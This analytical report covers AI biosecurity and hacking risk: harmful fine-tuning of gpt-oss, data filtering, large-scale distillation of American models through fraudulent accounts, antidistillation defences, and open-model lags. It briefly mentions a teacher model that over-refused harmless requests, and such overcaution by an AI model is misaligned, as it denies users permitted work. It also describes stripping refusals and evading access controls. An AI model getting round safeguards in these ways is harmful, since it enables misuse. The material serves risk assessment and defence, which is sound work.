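*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that a common explanation for the gap between the two trials, a lack of tacit knowledge, is incomplete. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people gain only by doing laboratory work. The paper re-examined the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks for one task in which participants had to choose materials before doing the practical work. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing correctly, and 12 of them completed the task, a success rate of 21 per cent that made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle. But only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method, so the success rate at the practical step could have been as high as 41 per cent.

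The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and think a new trial could find a larger benefit. It might, but the 29 participants who got the choice right may also have been more able than the others. If so, better advice would help the others less than you would expect from the 41 per cent.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more from AI models than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that it is risky to rely on people lacking them.

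### Training gpt-oss for harm before release

Less than three weeks after launching ChatGPT Agent with its new protections, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, partly to win business customers who wanted a model they could adapt. Because anyone would be able to retrain a copy, Wallace and colleagues tried to build the most dangerous version themselves before the release.

OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could train an existing model further but could not build an equally good one from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without making it worse at general science. They then trained it on biology questions while letting it search the web, and compared the resulting model with o3 and the best open models of the time.

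| Test | Harmful gpt-oss against o3 | Harmful gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Long written answers | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 |

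OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level, so it concluded that gpt-oss was too. The same exercise for hacking hardly improved the model.

Wallace and colleagues did not give DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models the same harmful training, which made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over other open models than it was. But they had fairly little training data and used simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did. Even so, they tested what people could turn the model into, which counting its refusals cannot measure.

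### The marginal-risk argument

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before the release whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the High level, and whether publishing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI answered no to both, and noted that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

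The second question concerns marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available. This reasoning is sound for a single release, because criminals who can already download one model gain little from a second of the same ability. But each more capable release raises the baseline against which developers judge the next one. Suppose every company publishes only if its model scores no more than four points above the best open model on a test of dangerous knowledge. Five companies releasing models in turn could each follow the rule and together raise the best score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

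In a race, the argument lets the least careful company's judgement replace that of the others. Once a rival has released a similar model, a cautious company that held its own back can publish it and truthfully say that it has added almost nothing. OpenAI's first question guards against this, because the High level doesn't change with what competitors publish. But as models improve, it becomes harder to answer no to that question.

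By June 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.2, was much stronger. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the model's overall ability about level with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. If so, an open model had probably overtaken Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent within 11 to 13 months of their developers adding protections. This is an inference from general ability, because CAISI did not test how well GLM-5.2 could help with a biological weapon. The model scored 91.4 per cent on GPQA Diamond, which includes graduate-level biology, about the same as the much newer Claude Opus 4.8.

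More direct evidence comes from the non-profit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The gap had been even shorter for o3, which never had the High label. A version of gpt-oss that OpenAI itself had made harmful equalled o3 on SecureBio's tests within four months of o3's release.

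CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. SaferAI, using different tasks, reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its biology requests. The difference matters little for determined attackers, who can remove the refusals.

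Testing of newer open models has focused on hacking. Z.AI delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of concerns about hacking, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes joint American and British tests of the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an American open model published in November, does cover biological weapons in its safety chapter. It reports that Beam refused or deflected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests, but that figure is an average across several kinds of harm and applies only to an unaltered copy of the model.

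### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to use knowledge that it still has, so a little fine-tuning can undo the training. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, tried to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, some of it filtered and some not.

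The filter worked in two stages. Software first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This step used almost no computing, and over 90 per cent of the documents passed it. A small language model then classified the rest to determine which to remove. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had flagged, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

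The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. A model that always picked the longest answer would score 46 per cent, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, and added a version with no choices. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these tests, and about equally well on unrelated subjects.

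The researchers then attacked their own models with fine-tuning. Earlier protections, added after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly disabled circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

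The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer, so someone could get around the filtering by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting the model to a search engine. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without AI. That makes the failure somewhat less worrying, but a beginner may need the model to explain the document.

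Ten thousand training steps is also a small obstacle in absolute terms, since the attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost under $140 at $4 per chip-hour. Good training text may be harder to get. The attack's training set came from a project that cost over $200,000, and assembling truly dangerous material would take more expertise.

OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model without the cut. This may not conflict with the results above, because halving a dataset probably leaves most of its facts somewhere in the remaining data, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document. Their models were also far smaller and weaker than gpt-oss, so it's unclear whether the method would work as well at the frontier.

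Later work is somewhat encouraging. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered the data and interrupted training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the model's knowledge as after filtering alone, though the model had only a billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced knowledge of the unwanted subject more in the larger models. It was still unclear whether this holds for specialised models that learn from biological sequences.

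Some developers of specialised biological AI tools withhold code, data or details of their methods. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) presents a test of whether general-purpose AI agents can reconstruct such tools from limited public information. If they can, an imitator can copy a tool without its weights or access to the original, and better coding models will also shorten developers' head start in biology.

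Competition also gives developers a reason not to filter virology out of their training data. A developer that does may lose a drug company's business to a rival whose model is better at virology.

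## 2024 to 2026: large-scale distillation of American models by Chinese developers

The cheap imitations of ChatGPT in 2023 picked up its style but little of its ability. Distillation has become much more effective since then. Developers now train student models on long reasoning traces that show how to reach an answer, and they also use strong models to grade answers and write exercises. American companies and security agencies accuse six Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. All six publish their models' weights, so anyone can soon use the abilities they copy.

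### Learning from reasoning traces

DeepSeek distilled its own model, R1, into six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It trained them on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the Qwen versions with R1, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (school mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) |
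|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model scored about nine-tenths as high as R1 on AIME, and the smallest scored just over a third as high. The smallest still did well on the easier mathematics test, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's broad abilities.

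To test how much the traces contributed, DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning instead, the trial-and-error method it had used for R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this version scored 47.0 per cent on AIME, about 26 points below the distilled one.

### Graders and exercises

Distillation can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's method for R1 compares 16 answers to the same problem, and if all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one right answer is

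1 − (1 − p)^16

This is only 1.6 per cent at p = 0.1 per cent, but 56 per cent at p = 5 per cent. Training a student model on a fairly small set of a stronger model's solutions can therefore get it to the point where practice begins to work. A good enough student doesn't need this help, as R1-Zero showed.

A program can check a mathematical answer but cannot easily check an essay or a business plan. For such tasks, a developer can have a strong model score each answer against a list of criteria, then train the student model to score higher. The strong model can also write the exercises. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, thinks that finding good exercises is often the hardest part of this work. But in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest American models as graders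 on any scale, because the scores are messy and the queries would cost too much.

### The accusations

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1's release. On 12 February 2026 it sent the House committee on competition with China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from its models automatically. The News reported that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. Google described a separate campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

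Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending Claude over 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes the letter Anthropic sent to two senators about this campaign. The table also includes Alibaba's reported targets, taken from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, an American think tank.

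| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it reportedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, control of computers, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said the developers had used resellers that spread their requests over many accounts and mixed them with other customers' traffic. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

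Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. An imitator can therefore start copying a model almost as soon as its developer releases it.

The US government took up the accusations in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which added Z.AI and StepFun to the four developers Anthropic had named. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024,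 probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review, published in November, of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of chips because they pay for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly. An earlier Reuters review, carried by MyJoyOnline, found that researchers linked to the Chinese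 military also used distillation to build specialised models.

### What the evidence supports

The published papers are the firmest evidence of distillation, because in them Chinese researchers describe their own use of American models, but those projects were modest and openly reported. The evidence for much larger, secret campaigns comes from statements by American companies and agencies. Anthropic gave specific grounds for its accusations, including shared payment methods and account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it did not publish the underlying records. It also favours tighter limits on chip sales to China and cited the campaigns in arguing for them.

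The case against DeepSeek is weaker than its prominence suggests. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert called 150,000 exchanges a small experiment that would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and thought most of the company's staff probably knew nothing about it. However, Anthropic could count only the requests to Claude that it had detected.

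The agencies' list of models also raises doubts. They name 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 came out after that, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. One, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025, after the period the agencies gave. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but in that case the list is little evidence of how the company built the original R1. The list also omits o1, the model R1 was built to match.

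The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. Distilling that model is very different from getting around a ban on access to Claude, yet the list includes both.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and claimed it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Six days later, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable (Park 2026, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*). Researchers replied that Fable 5 had been public only since 1 July, which left too little time to distill it and train such a large model (Shopifreaks 2026). Lambert also thought Fable 5 had probably had no effect on K3.

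The security agencies nevertheless repeated the claim in September, and they could be partly right. Some customers seem to have had access to a Fable model before 12 June, when new US restrictions led Anthropic to disable it worldwide. Moonshot could have used its outputs for a last round of fine-tuning, which can take only days, but could not have built most of K3's ability that way.

### The replies

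DeepSeek's researchers told peer reviewers for the journal Nature that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model might include text written by other AI models. The accused companies have otherwise mostly declined to comment.

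In July 2026, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked evidence and pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). This timing argument is reasonable for K3 but weaker for models that took longer to appear. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and called the accusations a double standard. After the September advisory, it described distillation as a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if the US punished Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

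Chinese officials were more flexible in private. According to AsiaOne, they told American officials at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

The charge of a double standard is partly justified. American developers trained their models on books, news articles and websites, often without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Stanford and Berkeley researchers distilled OpenAI's models in 2023 although its terms prohibited this, and Lambert knew of no action against any small developer for doing the same. American companies may also lawfully learn from Chinese open models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling, a Western model trained partly with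 the help of Kimi, and criticizes the fact that its developer could not have used GPT or Claude in this way.

Using a model its developer has published is still different from using thousands of false accounts to reach one its developer refuses to sell access to. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and US export controls don't cover it, so the dispute is mainly about broken contracts and deception. For defenders, however, it hardly matters whether the copying was lawful, because a dangerous ability spreads just as quickly either way.

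### How many tokens, and at what price

Epoch AI estimates that each of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distill R1 had about 5,000 tokens, which makes 4 billion in total. For exchanges with Claude, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. Applied to Anthropic's counts, this gives:

| Developer | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange | Tokens at 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
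| Moonshot | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 288 billion | 720 billion |

Epoch AI rounds MiniMax's exchanges to 10 million and estimates that they contained 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek needed to distill R1. Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset had 20 billion. Even the total from DeepSeek's exchanges may approach the amount that produced the small Qwen models, so it could have been enough to teach a narrow skill. But grading tasks produce short answers, and long coding sessions repeat much of their text, so the useful amount was probably lower in every case.

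Model output is cheap for what a follower gets from it. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for its mid-sized Claude models, so 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million. A company that cannot buy more chips can in effect rent its rivals' chips by paying for their models' output.

### How much time distillation saves

Epoch AI examined whether such shortcuts could make up for a large difference in compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Distillation seems to greatly reduce the training compute needed to do well on a single test. The distilled Qwen models did as well on MATH as ordinary models that would have needed at least hundreds of times more training compute. The reduction is smaller across a wide range of abilities. Olmo 3 beat similar open models with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was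 only one of the reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer weights than GPT-5, yet people preferred the larger model's answers only about 56 per cent of the time.

Based on this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

A rough calculation turns that saving into months. Suppose a follower's lag is proportional to the logarithm of the compute gap that remains. If the gap is G and distillation saves a factor of k, then

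months saved = current lag × log k / log(G / k)

With G = 10 and AISI's lag of four to seven months for hacking, the results are:

| Saving in compute (k) | Months saved |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 to 3 |
| 3 times | 4 to 6 |
| 5 times | 9 to 16 |

The answer depends heavily on k, which nobody has measured for hacking, and on the assumption that compute alone explains the lag. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of three, it would have roughly halved the lag. That would be a serious loss to defenders, who use that time to prepare.

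Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. In an index of test results in SCSP's report, the American lead over China was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. By the agencies' dates, the lead shrank most before the campaigns and then grew during them. It might have grown faster without distillation, and SCSP warns that these figures cannot separate the effect of copying from that of China's own engineering.

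An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American models, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because the best models now gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model has to train on its own answers. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that adding its answers to a student's training data can make the student worse.

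Chips also remain a constraint. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that DeepSeek delayed its V4 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and went back to Nvidia's. The delay suggests that distillation alone is not enough to build a frontier model.

A Chinese developer that lost access to American models could learn from open models instead, or pay experts to write out solutions, as American developers do. Interconnected predicts that a cut-off would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. If this is right, distillation mostly helps these developers gain abilities sooner that they would have reached anyway, and competition gives them the reason to hurry.

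### Why safeguards do not carry over

Distillation copies only what appears in the teacher's answers, so it does not transfer the teacher's filters or monitoring. A student model could learn the teacher's refusals, as the 2023 imitations of ChatGPT did, but a developer that wants good solutions to coding problems has little reason to collect refusals and can easily delete them.

The teacher's safeguards offer some protection, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon gives the student nothing to copy. They help less with general skills, because a student that learns to find and fix software faults from thousands of harmless examples can use much of the same skill to attack software.

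*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) states that distilled models often lose their teacher's safety training, but the losses vary. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave toxic answers to 20.3 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 17.7 per cent for ordinary chat models. Stereotyped answers rose from 4.9 to 10.5 per cent, while protection of private information improved.

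The refusals that survive distillation may be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that in a small Llama model distilled from R1, the opening sentence of the reasoning largely decided whether the model refused, while in gpt-oss-20b the decision developed gradually. This may be because the distilled model had learned to imitate deliberation without its full function. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that even student models trained on a teacher's safety reasoning were less safe than the teacher and sometimes fell back on the habits of their original base model.

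Developers can preserve safeguards during distillation, so losing them is partly a choice. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher model that refused nearly all harmless requests, and the student models learned its safety features without its excessive caution. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write acceptable answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored subjects. A company that can do this can also train its models to refuse requests for malware.

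### Detecting distillers

A distiller's requests differ from ordinary ones mainly in volume. Thousands of accounts send variations of the same prompt, all aimed at one skill. Anthropic has built software to recognise these patterns, and the security agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use the model as much as they can.

Single accounts are much harder to judge. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. The developer of the targeted model therefore has to find links between accounts. If a distiller spreads its requests over several providers, no single company sees the whole campaign, so the agencies want developers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they know. Sharing would make campaigns more expensive, but it would also pass information about honest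 customers between companies. Uren expects such measures to make some difference without stopping determined Chinese developers.

Detectors also make mistakes. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to distillers. A detector with hypothetical error rates that catches 95 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else would flag 23,750 distillers and 49,875 honest customers. When distillers are rare, even a good detector can flag more honest customers than distillers. Security teams are especially likely to be wrongly flagged because, like distillers, they send repetitive requests in bulk when they use a model to check thousands of programs for flaws.

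Anthropic has tightened its checks on students, security researchers and startups because distillers often posed as them. Honest members of these groups now have to do more to prove who they are, including some of the defenders who most need early access.

### Hidden and altered answers

Google at first showed Gemini's full reasoning, then hid it, as OpenAI had done with its own models. This denies distillers the most useful training material, but it also prevents users from checking how the model reached an answer and deprives researchers of a way to study it. Distillers have looked for ways around the restriction. DeepSeek allegedly gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

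Another approach is to show the reasoning but make it a bad teacher. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a method that changes how a model chooses each word. In simplified form, the chance of choosing word x becomes proportional to

p(x) × exp(λ h(x))

Here p(x) is the word's normal probability, h(x) estimates how much the word would harm a student model trained on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Suppose the model would normally write "so" with probability 0.6 and "thus" with probability 0.4, and that h is 0 for "so" and 1 for "thus". At λ = 1, "thus" becomes more likely, with probability 0.64. Over thousands of words, such choices can spoil a trace as training data while the final answer stays correct. The defender does not know which model the distiller will train, so it has to estimate h using a stand-in model.

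A stronger setting pushes the model further from what it would naturally write. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method could produce reasoning that switched languages or contained meaningless fragments, even when the answer was right. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) also reports a conflict between protecting the model and keeping its language natural. Rewriting the reasoning after the model has finished it may work better. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that this cut student models' accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent.

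These experiments do not show how well the defences would work against a large company. According to the security agencies, Chinese developers already test the answers they collect for signs of tampering and switch to another route when a provider blocks them. A distiller can also discard damaged traces, or use the correct answers alone for reinforcement learning.

The agencies advise companies to subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers. This is riskier than a ban for honest users who are wrongly suspected. A banned customer can complain, but one who gets a slightly worse answer may never notice, and may rely on it to repair a program or plan an experiment.

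*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) instead adds a statistical pattern to a model's answers. A student model trained on those answers picks up the pattern, so the developer can later detect the copying. This could help settle disputes like the one over K3, but only after the student has been trained.

### Keeping the model off the market

A developer can prevent distillation most reliably by not selling access, or by selling it only to customers it has checked. Like any staged release, this can lengthen defenders' head start, but it also denies access to everyone else, including small companies and hospitals that have no way to get approved.

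Lambert noted in February 2026 that Anthropic could restrict its newest models to its own products, but predicted that no leading developer would risk giving up its API. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced a model but offered it only to selected organisations because of what it could do to other people's software.

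## 2023 to 2026: how far open-weight models trail closed ones

In mid-2026, estimates of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones ranged from about two months to ten. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests people choose and how they count the months.

### Measuring a lag

To measure a lag, choose a score S on some test, find the first closed model and the first open model to reach it, and subtract the dates:

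lag(S) = date of the first open model to reach S − date of the first closed model to reach S

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. Applied to the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the formula gives very different answers depending on the value of S.

| Score | First closed model | First open model | Lag |
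|---|---|---|---|
| 145.5 | o3, 16 April 2025 | Qwen3-235B, 25 July 2025 | 3.3 months |
| 146 | o3, 16 April 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 December 2025 | 7.5 months |
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 8.4 months |
| 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 5.0 months |

Raising S by half a point, from 145.5 to 146, more than doubles the lag. Alibaba's Qwen model scored 145.8, and the first open model to pass 146 came out over four months later. Half a point is also far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The range for Kimi K2.6, for example, is 148.4 to 159.3.

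Epoch AI allows for this noise by treating an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. It recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and the open model counts as level if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The daily gap averaged four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It would have averaged six months if Epoch AI had required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

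These gaps are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago closed models were no better than the current best open model. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, which put it 5.0 months behind on the day of its release. No open model on the index had beaten it by 28 May, so the gap had grown to 6.3 months. Measuring only on release days therefore tends to give shorter lags than averaging over every day.

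A gap measured by looking back also doesn't show how long open models will take to match today's best model. When K2.6 came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 157.7, six points higher. Nobody could know the lag at that score until an open model reached it. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record to 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Defenders most need to know the lag at the score where a particular capability becomes dangerous. That lag can be much longer or shorter than the average, as the table shows.

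### Estimates since 2024

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of the gap between open and closed models, including one from a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones. It built a separate index for hacking from about fifteen tests, which mostly measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, according to its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. Open models trail by six to seven months on this index, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

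Others have used different measures. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, which rated models by how long the hacking tasks they could complete would take a human. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days it took individual open models to reach the scores of earlier closed models.

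| Date | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI's early estimate | about 12 |
| October 2025 | ECI | about 3 |
| 2023 to 2025 | ECI, Chinese models against American ones | 7 on average |
| Early 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| May 2026 | ECI | 4 |
| Mid-2026 | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Mid-2026 | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 |
| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
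| July 2026 | AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 (93 days) |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 6 (177 days) |

The drop from a year to three months at the top of the table comes mostly from a change of method. The 2024 estimate did not use the ECI, and the October 2025 figure is an average for the whole period since January 2023, so the two estimates cover overlapping periods. Epoch AI also gave the later figure a wide uncertainty range of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

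The comparison between countries measures the lag of Chinese models rather than of open models. It includes closed Chinese models and leaves out American open models such as Llama. The Chinese lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023.

Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models also trailed closed ones by 5.7 months, so they could complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

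### The AI Security Institute's hacking tests

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks covering skills such as attacking websites, breaking codes and working out what a compiled program does. It rated 18 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight as needing at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

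AISI also put the models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The models started with access to the network and had to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both models were further behind in the simulated network. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking.

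AISI used these results to estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had given a gap of six to ten months.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan. No defenders were trying to stop the attack, so the results do not show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

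The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' listed prices, a full network run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help if success depends partly on luck, but much less if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

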